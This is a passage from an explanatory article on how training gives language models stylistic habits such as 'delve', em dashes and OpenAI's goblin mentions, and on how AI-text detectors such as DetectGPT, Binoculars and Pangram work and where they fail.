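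*為 Claude Fable 5.1 撰寫提示*, Anthropic's guide to writing prompts for Claude Fable 5.1, acknowledges that earlier models used too many bullet points and too much bold text in chat. Many programmers therefore added instructions against formatting. Fable 5.1 tends to use less formatting, so Anthropic now recommends removing those instructions. The guide also warns that although Fable 5.1 seldom uses clichés, its prose can be denser than Fable 5's, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. To fix this, the guide suggests instructions as short as "Please remove all mannered prose."

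None of this explains how Anthropic cut em dashes by 99% between two consecutive versions. Druck suspects that developers test for well-known tells and train them away, but told Franzen this was a guess. The guess is reasonable for em dashes, because so large a drop is unlikely to be chance. It is less likely that anyone intended a model to use "this matters" at 116 times the human rate. New habits can easily be accidents of training, as with the "goblins" that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 kept mentioning.

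## How training produces the habits

A model could pick up a habit at several stages of training. The habit may already be common in the pre-training text. In preference training, raters may favour it, and the reward model trained to predict their choices may exaggerate this preference. Developers also train new models on answers from older ones, which could pass a habit on. Several of these causes can apply to the same habit, but the evidence is better for some than for others.

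### Training data

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, first identified which words needed explaining. In 26.7 million PubMed abstracts, about 7,300 words were significantly more common in 2024 than in 2020. Starting with the largest increases, they set aside words with an obvious cause, such as "omicron", until they had 50 without one. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries, and kept only the words it used significantly more than the human authors had. They needed this step because some words become more common for other reasons. "Mash", for example, had become ten times as common, though ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it. The final list had 21 words, including "intricate", "underscores" and "delves". "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

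Juzek and Ward found the 21 words far more often in ChatGPT's abstracts than in likely parts of its training text, including preprint abstracts, news and Wikipedia. This suggests that ChatGPT isn't simply using the words as often as its training text did, though OpenAI has not published that text.

They also tested a popular theory that "delve" comes from the English of the workers who trained the models, perhaps Nigerian English. They searched a collection of texts from many varieties of English and found none in which the words were especially common. This test is weak because most of the samples had only about a million words each. Even in the abstracts of 2020, "delve" occurred only 0.58 times per million words, so a sample of that size could easily contain it once or not at all.

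Training data must matter to some extent, since a model has to learn a word somewhere. Most of the syntactic templates that Shaib and colleagues found in OLMo's output were also common in its pre-training data. But imitation alone doesn't explain why a model would use a word many times as often as it appears in the model's training data.

### Before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward next measured how predictable the human abstracts and ChatGPT's versions were to the base and post-trained models of Meta's Llama 2. Lower scores mean more predictable text. The base model scored almost the same on both, with 1.62 on the human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's. The post-trained model scored 1.05 on the human abstracts and 0.89 on ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to it. Post-training had apparently moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, although the scores cover whole abstracts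 and could reflect sentence patterns as much as words.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 abstracts from the halfway point and counted the words each version used. The post-trained model used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the base model. For "nuanced" the rates were 51 and 0.6, but that ratio is unreliable because the base model used the word only once or twice in total.

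Post-training made 814 words significantly more common, and the post-trained model used 813 of them more than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts. The list includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused by LLMs. It also includes "radar", because a few abstracts were about radar and only the post-trained model stayed on the subject.

This is good evidence that models pick up the words during post-training, and Reinhart and colleagues found the same for grammar. It doesn't show that preference training is responsible, because the post-trained Llama had also learned from example answers. Juzek and Ward knew of no evidence that example answers cause overuse, but later studies make it harder to assume that they don't.

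### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference training rewards a model for answers that score well, and usually also penalises it for drifting away from the model it started as. Without the penalty, it could end up writing strange text that happens to get high scores. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × drift

Here p0(y) is the probability of an answer y before preference training, p(y) is its probability afterwards, and r(y) is its reward. Drift is the average of ln(p(y) / p0(y)) over the new model's answers, and β sets how much it counts. At the best balance, r(y) − β ln(p(y) / p0(y)) is the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the total. Rearranging gives the standard result:

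p(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand values still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model can make a point with a certain phrasing, which has a probability of 2%, or with a plainer alternative, which has 98%. The phrasing has a reward advantage of 0.3, and β is 0.1. Its weight grows by a factor of exp(0.3 / 0.1), or about 20.1, while the alternative's stays the same:

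0.02 × 20.1 = 0.402

0.402 / (0.402 + 0.98) ≈ 29%

If an essay has ten places where the phrasing could appear, training raises the chance that it appears at least once from 18% to 97%, and the trained model uses it about three times on average. These figures depend heavily on the penalty, β. The phrasing would appear in only 5% of such places with β at 0.3, and in 89% with β at 0.05.

Training can turn a preference too slight for any one rater to notice in themselves into a habit that readers notice. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, in which an answer with a reward advantage of d wins a share 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) of comparisons. An advantage of 0.3 wins only 57% of them, which puts the raters' odds in favour of the phrasing at about 1.35 to 1. Training with β at 0.1 multiplies the language model's odds of using the phrasing by 1.35 to the tenth power, or about 20.

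The formula describes the best possible solution, and real training may stop well short of it. Some training also has no drift penalty, so the formula sets no limit on how common a favoured phrasing can become. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) notes that the last training stage of the open model family Olmo 3 has no such penalty.

### Do raters prefer these words?

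In their first study, Juzek and Ward showed pairs of abstracts to 201 people in India. In each pair, one abstract had at least three of the 21 words and the other had none. After exclusions, 607 ratings remained. Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, though the difference could be due to chance.

In half of the pairs, the version with the listed words had a form of "delve" in its first sentence, and participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they leaned very slightly towards the listed words, but again by no more than chance could produce. "Delve", the most famous LLM word, seemed to put participants off, and Juzek and Ward suspect this was because they already associated it with ChatGPT. If so, a test from 2024 can't show what raters thought of the word when they helped to train the first ChatGPT models, before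 it was notorious. The prompts also required ChatGPT to include particular words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

The second study avoided both problems. Juzek and Ward had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and discarded any with well-known LLM words such as "delve". They then paired versions that had many of the words favoured by post-training with versions of similar length that had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. After they excluded the nearly half who failed the attention checks or answered too quickly, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters preferred the versions with more of the words 52.4% of the time. In pairs with "nuanced", they did so only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because people had become suspicious of that word too.

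A simple test makes this result significant, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. The paper's second analysis allows for this. It gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error that works out at about 1.6 percentage points, so it can't rule out an even split. (The paper calls this result highly significant too, but the test it reports asks whether the share differs from zero, when it should ask about 50%.)

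Even if the preference is real, it looks too small to explain the increase in these words. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4% preference rate means a reward advantage of about 0.1. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, that advantage multiplies the odds of the preferred abstract by 2.6. The abstracts in the test differed by several words at once, so the effect of any single word is probably smaller, yet Llama's use of "underscore" rose about 29-fold. Either the penalty was much weaker, or the original raters liked the words more than these participants did, or something else in post-training added to the effect.

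### Typical answers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters have a more general preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. To measure it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The answer that was more predictable to a base model tended to be rated more helpful.

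They write the reward as the answer's real usefulness plus α ln p0(y), where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula gives

p(y) ∝ p0(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(usefulness / β)

When answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels out and only the power remains. Suppose a base model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 20%. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing the three shares and rescaling them gives 78%, 17% and 5%, so the river's share grows even if nobody prefers rivers in particular.

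Measuring typicality with two different base models gave estimates for α of 0.57 and 0.65. These can't be used directly in the formula, because the test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Some of the apparent bias may also be good judgement, since a clear, well-organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful than another that is equally correct.

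Typicality bias plausibly explains the similar answers that Jiang and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain the overuse of "delve" or "underscore". The base version of Llama rarely used "underscore", and a preference for typical text should have made the word even rarer. Training must have rewarded such rare words for some other reason.

### Reward models

The reward model has to generalise from a limited number of comparisons by raters. *Not X, but When* tests five public reward models on the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y". It takes answers from commercial models and edits only the sentence containing the construction, either reversing it to "Y, not X" or keeping only Y. It also classifies whether the context gives any reason to reject X.

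Even when the contrast was unnecessary, three of the five reward models scored "not X, but Y" above the reversed version in 68–77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth preferred the reversed version. The first three still preferred "not X, but Y" in pairs that another model had rated as equally good.

Developers also use ordinary LLMs as judges. Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred answers with a "not X but Y" contrast to answers with only Y, with an average score of 0.63, where 0.5 would be neutral. The score was practically the same whether or not the context called for a contrast. GPT-6.1-sol's preference was much weaker, at 0.52 for unnecessary contrasts, and context made just as little difference. One answer denied that Lionel Messi won his World Cup title "because he finally won", which nobody had suggested. Claude judged the sentence slightly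 odd logically but preferred it for its passion.

A reward model with this bias could teach a model the habit even if raters didn't share it, but it is less clear whether this has happened. The study followed five families of open models through training. The construction became more common in all five after training on example answers, and again after preference training in the two families with a suitable version. But 10 of the 12 versions used it at about half the human rate or less, while the commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people. The open models therefore never acquired the habit the study set out to explain.

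The public preference data for those two families doesn't explain the rise either. In one dataset of 376,910 pairs, the construction appeared in 253 preferred answers and 200 rejected ones. Adjusting for length and the share of Chinese text eliminated the difference.

### OpenAI's goblins

The goblin case is unusual because the developer could examine its own rewards and training data. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026), the investigation began in November 2025, soon after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

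The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis found that they were concentrated in responses written with "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. Staff used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This percentage measures how consistent the bias was, but not how large.

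This does not explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions. The team tracked both words during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. In the formula, a reward multiplies a phrase's odds, so one would expect similar proportional growth if the model had learned a single adjustment and applied it everywhere. Nerdy could still produce far more goblins because it started from a higher rate.

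OpenAI also describes a loop. Rewarded answers contain the tic, the model produces more of them, and some of its answers become example answers for later training. The example data for GPT-5.5 did contain many goblins and gremlins, and further checks turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

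The evidence for the reward's role is strong because it includes both the words' concentration in one personality and a direct check of the scores. The loop is plausible but less certain. OpenAI found the words in the example data but doesn't report comparing models trained with and without those examples.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied how such habits spread under controlled conditions. They trained small models, each with a different system prompt, on answers that always included the word "goblin", then tested them with other prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the word appeared under almost every prompt. After training with some other prompts, it appeared mostly under the prompt used in training.

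The team repeated this with three other behaviours, for 120 trained models in all. The further a prompt moved a model's internal state from its default, the more the new behaviour stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. This suggests that a tic is most likely to spread when it enters the training of the ordinary assistant, as it would have through OpenAI's loop.

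### Training on other models' answers

Karouzos and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effect of training on example answers, though they measured variety rather than particular words. They compared 7B versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from the model produced by that stage and then learned from a wider mix of sources. A third group, RL-Zero, skipped example answers and preference training and went straight to the final stage, training with rewards.

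For each of 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's variety:

| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Final rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think ended training with 38% of the base model's variety. Nearly all of the loss came before preference training began, so preference training can't fully explain uniform answers. The two teachers are a likely reason for the loss, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because Think's data also differed in subject and format. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that learning from examples can also leave a model too varied, depending on the model and the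 data, which fits the idea that the examples matter more than the method.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that using the model differently is not enough to restore the lost variety. When they switched off the Think models' reasoning, the variety did not return. But Zhang and colleagues found that a prompt asking for several answers and their probabilities raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, recovering about two thirds of the base model's diversity. At least in the models they tested, much of the variety was still there, but ordinary prompts did not bring it out.

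Sun and colleagues showed that training on another model's answers can also pass on a recognisable style. A model could therefore learn to use "delve" often even if its developer hired no raters who like the word, so comparing Llama before and after post-training can't show how much raters contributed.

### Em dashes and markdown

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) proposes that language models' use of em dashes begins with the markdown in their pre-training text. Markdown formats plain text with ordinary characters, such as a hash sign for a heading or a hyphen for a list item. It is common on sites such as GitHub and Reddit, which supply a lot of training text. On this hypothesis, models learn from markdown to treat dashes as boundaries between units of text, and the em dash is the only such mark they can still use when they have to write plain prose. Post-training then makes the habit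 stronger or weaker.

Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. In a second round, the prompt also asked for flowing prose without markdown, headings, bullet points, bold text or lists. These are some of the results, in em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Model | No restriction | No markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
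| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed nearly all headings, lists and bold text from every model's essays, but some models kept most of their dashes. In a further test, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 dashes per 1,000 words when the prompt banned them. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so several of the models were well within the human range.

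These differences between companies show that post-training has a large influence on dashes, but they are weak evidence about markdown's role. Freeburg did not vary any model's training data. A model told not to use markdown might keep em dashes whatever their origin, because the instruction doesn't mention them. Claude's near-total drop may be better evidence of a link between dashes and formatting, but it fits badly with the idea that dashes survive because models don't treat them as formatting. Freeburg concedes that the hypothesis is hard to falsify, since post-training could have amplified the tendency where the rate is high and suppressed it where the rate is low.

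The comparison with a base model doesn't help much either. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in 8,186 words, less than a sixth of the average human rate, and the post-trained version used none. Freeburg still takes the four as a sign of a hidden tendency.

There are simpler explanations. Raters may think that dashes sound educated, and Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of them in response to users' preferences. Goedecke, quoted in 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, thinks that models picked them up from classic literature. Freeburg suggests testing a model trained mostly on books or transcripts of speech. Old books would be more useful, because a model trained on them should use few em dashes if the habit comes from markdown and many if it comes from old novels.

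## How detection software works

Detectors are either zero-shot detectors or trained classifiers. Zero-shot detectors use an ordinary language model to calculate how predictable a text is and compare the result with a cut-off, so they need no labelled examples. Trained classifiers learn the difference from texts labelled "human" or "LLM". Both types rely on patterns that language models produce unintentionally. Developers can also add a deliberate pattern, called a watermark, for example by making the model use certain tokens unusually often.

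### Perplexity

A zero-shot detector runs the text through a language model and records the probability that the model gave to each token, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a text of L tokens with probabilities p1 to pL:

log perplexity = −(1/L) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pL)

perplexity = e^(log perplexity)

Suppose that each word of "It rained on Tuesday" is one token and that a model gives these probabilities:

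| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| It | 10% | 2.30 |
| rained | 1% | 4.61 |
| on | 50% | 0.69 |
| Tuesday | 20% | 1.61 |

The last column adds up to 9.21. Dividing by four gives a log perplexity of 2.30 and a perplexity of 10, so on average the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If the last word were "Neptune", with a probability of 0.002%, the perplexity would be 100.

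The simplest detector flags any text with a perplexity below a cut-off. This works to some extent because an LLM chooses likely tokens, while people choose words for what they want to say and often pick less likely ones. GPTZero, a commercial detector, once used perplexity together with burstiness, by which it meant how much perplexity varied within a document. According to GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, it dropped both in autumn 2023 and switched to a trained neural network.

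### Where perplexity misleads

Perplexity is also low for famous texts. A model trained on many copies of the Declaration of Independence can predict almost every word of it, so a detector that relies on perplexity may attribute it to an LLM. Emi (2025), in *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, discusses this example and argues that such detectors are also biased against people writing in a second language. Learners often use simple, common words, which are easier to predict.

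Formulaic writing has the same problem. *The Perplexity Trap* (Banerjee, 2026) argues that European patent law, which requires claims to be clear and concise, pushes human drafters towards the same predictable prose that LLMs write. In all these cases, a teacher or patent examiner wants to know whether a model wrote the text, but low perplexity only indicates that one could easily have written it.

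A detector can also mistake a model's text for human writing when the prompt asks for something odd. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem, after a prompt asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are predictable given the prompt, but a detector usually has only the answer, where the combination is surprising and so looks like a sign of human writing.

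### DetectGPT and Fast-DetectGPT

The best-known zero-shot detectors of 2023 and 2024 compared a text with possible alternatives to it. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is based on the idea that small changes affect LLM text and human text differently. A model's own text consists mostly of words to which the model assigns high probability, so changing a few of them usually makes the passage less probable. Similar changes to a human text may make it more or less probable. The method is said to measure curvature because, if probability were height on a map, LLM text would tend to be near the top of a hill, where every step leads down.

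DetectGPT hides random two-word stretches of the passage until 15% of the words are missing, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. After repeating this about 100 times, it calculates:

score = (ln p(original) − average ln p(rewrites)) / standard deviation of ln p(rewrites)

For example, if the original has a log probability of −200 and the rewrites average −212 with a standard deviation of 4, the score is 3, which suggests that an LLM wrote the original. A human passage with a log probability of −250, whose rewrites average −249 with the same standard deviation, would score −0.25.

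On news articles by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. But DetectGPT was designed to use probabilities from the model suspected of writing the text, and ChatGPT did not provide them. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that DetectGPT, using a substitute model, had an AUROC of only 0.72 on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

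Their own method, Fast-DetectGPT, doesn't rewrite the passage. At each position it keeps the preceding text as it is and considers the other tokens that a model might have chosen there. The model has already calculated all their probabilities, so one pass through the text is enough, and the method runs about 340 times faster. The score is the same kind of difference as before:

score = (ln p(text) − expected ln p) / standard deviation

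The expected value is the average log probability that the tokens would have if the model had chosen them itself. It depends on the context. A token with a probability of 5% is ordinary after "It rained on", which many days and places could follow, but surprising after "Merry", where "Christmas" is nearly certain. In tests by Bao and colleagues, human texts typically scored near 0 and LLM texts near 3, and the AUROC on ChatGPT and GPT-4 text rose to 0.93.

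### Binoculars

Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, makes a similar correction with two closely related models, Falcon-7B and its post-trained version, Falcon-7B-Instruct:

Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

The numerator measures how unpredictable the actual text is under one model. The denominator, log cross-perplexity, estimates how unpredictable the next token would be under one model if the other had chosen it. It is the average of −Σ a ln b over all the points in the text, where a and b are the probabilities that the two models give to a possible next token and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A score well below 1 means that the actual words were more predictable than a machine's choices would have been at the same points.

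The capybara passage had a high log perplexity of 2.20, which made it look human. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, so the log cross-perplexity must have been about 3.0. Almost any continuation would have been surprising in a story about an astrophysicist capybara, and GPT-4's words were less surprising than most. The score was below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified the passage as LLM text.

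Binoculars still put 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried on the LLM side of the cut-off, including the US Constitution, which scored 0.76. They reply that Binoculars measures how likely it is that a similar model could have generated a text, and a model can certainly generate the Constitution. This is fair, but it makes the score poor evidence of who wrote any text that a model may have memorised.

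### What later tests found

In the original experiments, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts with a false positive rate of 0.01%. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found far lower detection rates for scientific abstracts that 23 LLM versions had rewritten. With cut-offs that gave a 1% false positive rate on human-written abstracts, Fast-DetectGPT caught a median of 4.3% of the rewrites and Binoculars 2.5%.

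Rewritten abstracts are hard to detect because they keep the author's content and often some of the wording. Detection also depends on which model produced the text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) tested Binoculars on LLM-generated peer reviews. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 99.1% of the reviews by Llama 3.1 70B but only 34.5% of those by GPT-4o. Someone who doesn't know which model may have written a text can't tell which of these rates applies.

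Trained detectors can be much better than untrained ones at identifying text edited by LLMs. *SnapJudge* (2026) compares several detectors on MIRAGE, a dataset that includes texts LLMs had polished or rewritten. Fast-DetectGPT detected 0.2% of these texts and Binoculars at most 1.5%, while the larger version of EditLens, a trained detector, detected 71% of the polished texts and 76% of the rewritten ones. In another dataset, all three missed most texts that had received only minor polishing.

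### Training on labelled pairs

A trained classifier usually starts as an ordinary language model. Dugan and colleagues took Google's Gemma 2 2B and replaced the part that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs the probability that a text is from an LLM. They then fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on a narrower task, using 610,000 labelled texts. For each text, the training procedure calculates

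loss = −ln(probability given to the correct label)

The loss is 0.11 if the classifier gives an LLM text a 90% chance of being LLM text, and 2.30 if it gives only 10%. Training reduces the average loss. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) contrasts fine-tuning with older classifiers, whose features researchers chose in advance. Fine-tuning saves them that work but makes the classifier's decisions harder to explain.

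What the classifier learns depends heavily on the examples. Like the fraud classifier, it may find a shortcut, such as a difference in topic. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram Labs, which sells a widely used detector, avoids this. The company took a sample from a pool of about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, then had LLMs write a "synthetic mirror" of each sampled document, on the same topic and of about the same length.

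For a review, the prompt gives the business, the star rating and the number of words. For an essay, a model first suggests a title for the human essay and then writes its own essay under that title. Some prompts also supply the opening sentences, which pushes the model towards the human writer's style and makes the pair harder to tell apart. Goldsmith-Pinkham's illustration, a continuation of an economics paper, is a mirror of this kind. Emi and Spero also remove openers such as "Sure, here is an essay", since the classifier would otherwise learn to look only for those.

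More data of this kind soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at around 40,000 examples per type of text, and even with a million examples in total, accuracy stayed below 98%. Most new examples were so easy that the classifier learned almost nothing from them. Pangram therefore looked for hard ones, in a process called hard negative mining:

1. Train a first classifier on human texts and their mirrors.
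2. Run it on the large pool of human texts and collect those that it wrongly classifies as LLM text.
3. Generate a mirror of each of these texts.
4. Add the human texts and their mirrors to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags dry encyclopedia entries. If Pangram added only the human entries, the classifier could learn that all dry, encyclopedic text is human. With the mirrors from the third step, it has to find some other difference between the human entries and their mirrors.

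On human texts held out from this process, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and for Wikipedia articles from 5.34% to 0.05%. These are Pangram's own figures, and most of the held-out texts came from the same sources as the training data. Emails are a better test because Pangram left them out of training. Their false positive rate also fell sharply from 6.60%, though Emi and Spero give the final rate as 0.00% in one place and 0.8% in another.

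Pangram later extended the method to LLM texts mistaken for human writing. Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025), in *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, also searched for the LLM texts that the classifier got most wrong and added them to the training data with their human counterparts.

### Unfamiliar texts and new models

Trained classifiers tend to do worse on texts unlike their training data. The fine-tuned Gemma had an AUROC of 0.998 on new texts from the collection it was trained on, but 0.856 on a test set from other sources. In *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, Thorat (2026) suggests that such drops come from overfitting, where a classifier learns peculiarities of one dataset that don't hold elsewhere.

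A new LLM can cause the same problem. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram on 100 human abstracts from 2010 and on counterparts written by several models. Shortly after GPT-5.4 was released, Pangram 3.2 classified every human abstract correctly but also classified 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully human. A later version, Pangram 3.3.2, did much better, presumably because its training data included text from GPT-5.4. A trained detector's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the detector is older than the suspected model.

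### From windows to a verdict

A classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the limit for Pangram 3.1 is 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) explains how the software handles longer documents. The software first cuts the text into overlapping windows of a fixed size and scores each one. Where a score is uncertain or neighbouring windows get different labels, it scores smaller windows to find the boundary between human and LLM text. It then assigns the window scores to sentences and joins neighbouring sentences with similar scores into longer passages.

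It can't resolve passages shorter than about 75 words, so it can't reliably pick out a single LLM sentence in a human paragraph. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the next major version is better at finding boundaries between human and LLM text and at recognising scattered edits.

The score becomes a verdict when someone chooses cut-offs. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, give these:

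| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | Human |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Lightly AI-assisted |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Moderately AI-assisted |
| 0.75 or more | AI |

A score of 0.8 is not an 80% chance that an LLM wrote the text, because Pangram's score represents how much AI was involved.

Researchers can choose a cut-off by scoring many texts certainly written by humans. The study of 23 LLM versions set each detector's cut-off so that 1% of 5,000 human abstracts scored above it. At the same cut-off, the rate may be quite different for essays or emails, whose scores can be distributed differently. Pangram's developers would rather miss LLM text than accuse a human writer, so they adjust both the training and the final scores to make false positives a fifth as likely as false negatives.

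A long document needs another rule for combining its windows. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) calculates the share of a book's windows that Pangram labels as anything other than human. A share above 25% means "substantial AI text", and any smaller share above zero means "light AI text". One false flag is therefore enough to label a human book "light AI text". If each window had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, independently of the others, a human book with 400 windows would have a 33% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999^400 ≈ 0.33).

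Real rates may well be lower. Goldsmith-Pinkham used Pangram on economics papers and found almost none from 2022 that it classified as AI, while almost half of the papers on the preprint server arXiv had at least one flagged window of 300 words. (Pangram provided $5,000 of credits for the analysis.)

### Do detectors use the tells that readers notice?

*SV-Detect* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could detect text written by language models using surface cues that a person could also look for, such as em dashes, curly quotation marks, bold text, headings and certain polished phrases. Its AUROC was 0.76–0.82 on one collection of texts and 0.88–0.91 on another, which is far better than guessing but not reliable enough to justify accusing anyone.

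Dugan and colleagues examined trained classifiers with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a model's internal activity into a long list of features. Nearly all the features are inactive at any given point in a text, and each ideally responds to one recognisable thing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a short description of each feature from examples, then used only that description to predict how strongly other texts would activate the feature. The team kept only the features whose descriptions led to accurate predictions. A simple classifier trained on these features performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned Gemma.

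These are some of the features that mattered most for peer reviews, with the number of reviews in which each was active:

| Feature | Human reviews | LLM reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold headings | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" to express an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
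| A closing bracket followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

An attentive reader might notice the bold headings and perhaps the word "thorough", but hardly anyone would notice that LLM reviews almost never end a sentence with a bracket. Half of these features are signs of human writing, whereas the lists of signs written for human readers mostly describe LLM text.

To check that the features affected the decisions, the team had Gemini rewrite LLM texts while changing less than 30% of the tokens. When they asked only for more human writing, at most 8.7% of the classifiers' verdicts changed to "human". Listing well-known signs of AI writing in the prompt was much less effective than listing the features the classifier had used. After three rounds with updated lists of those features, 60–100% of the verdicts changed. Removing the well-known signs therefore seems to leave a classifier with plenty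 of other evidence.

Peer reviews may be unusually easy to classify. A simple classifier that used only punctuation, grammar and common function words was also almost perfect on them, but it did much worse than the fine-tuned Gemma on more varied texts. When the team built a classifier on Gemma without fine-tuning it for detection, its most important features included some that had little to do with style, such as HTML code and the standard wording of software licences. This classifier still did better on unfamiliar texts than the fine-tuned Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.942 on the test set compared with 0.856. Dugan and colleagues suspect that Gemma had already learned to represent LLM text during pre-training.

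The findings above did not come from tests of Pangram, which may rely on other features. For instance, it ignores capital letters and spacing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compared Pangram's scores with simple properties of 1,344 texts, some of which an LLM had revised. The scores had a correlation of 0.34 with the share of long words and 0.35 with the share of words from a standard academic vocabulary list. The second correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation in the ranking of scores, so academic vocabulary can explain only a small part of what Pangram measures.

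## How reliably software and human readers tell the two apart

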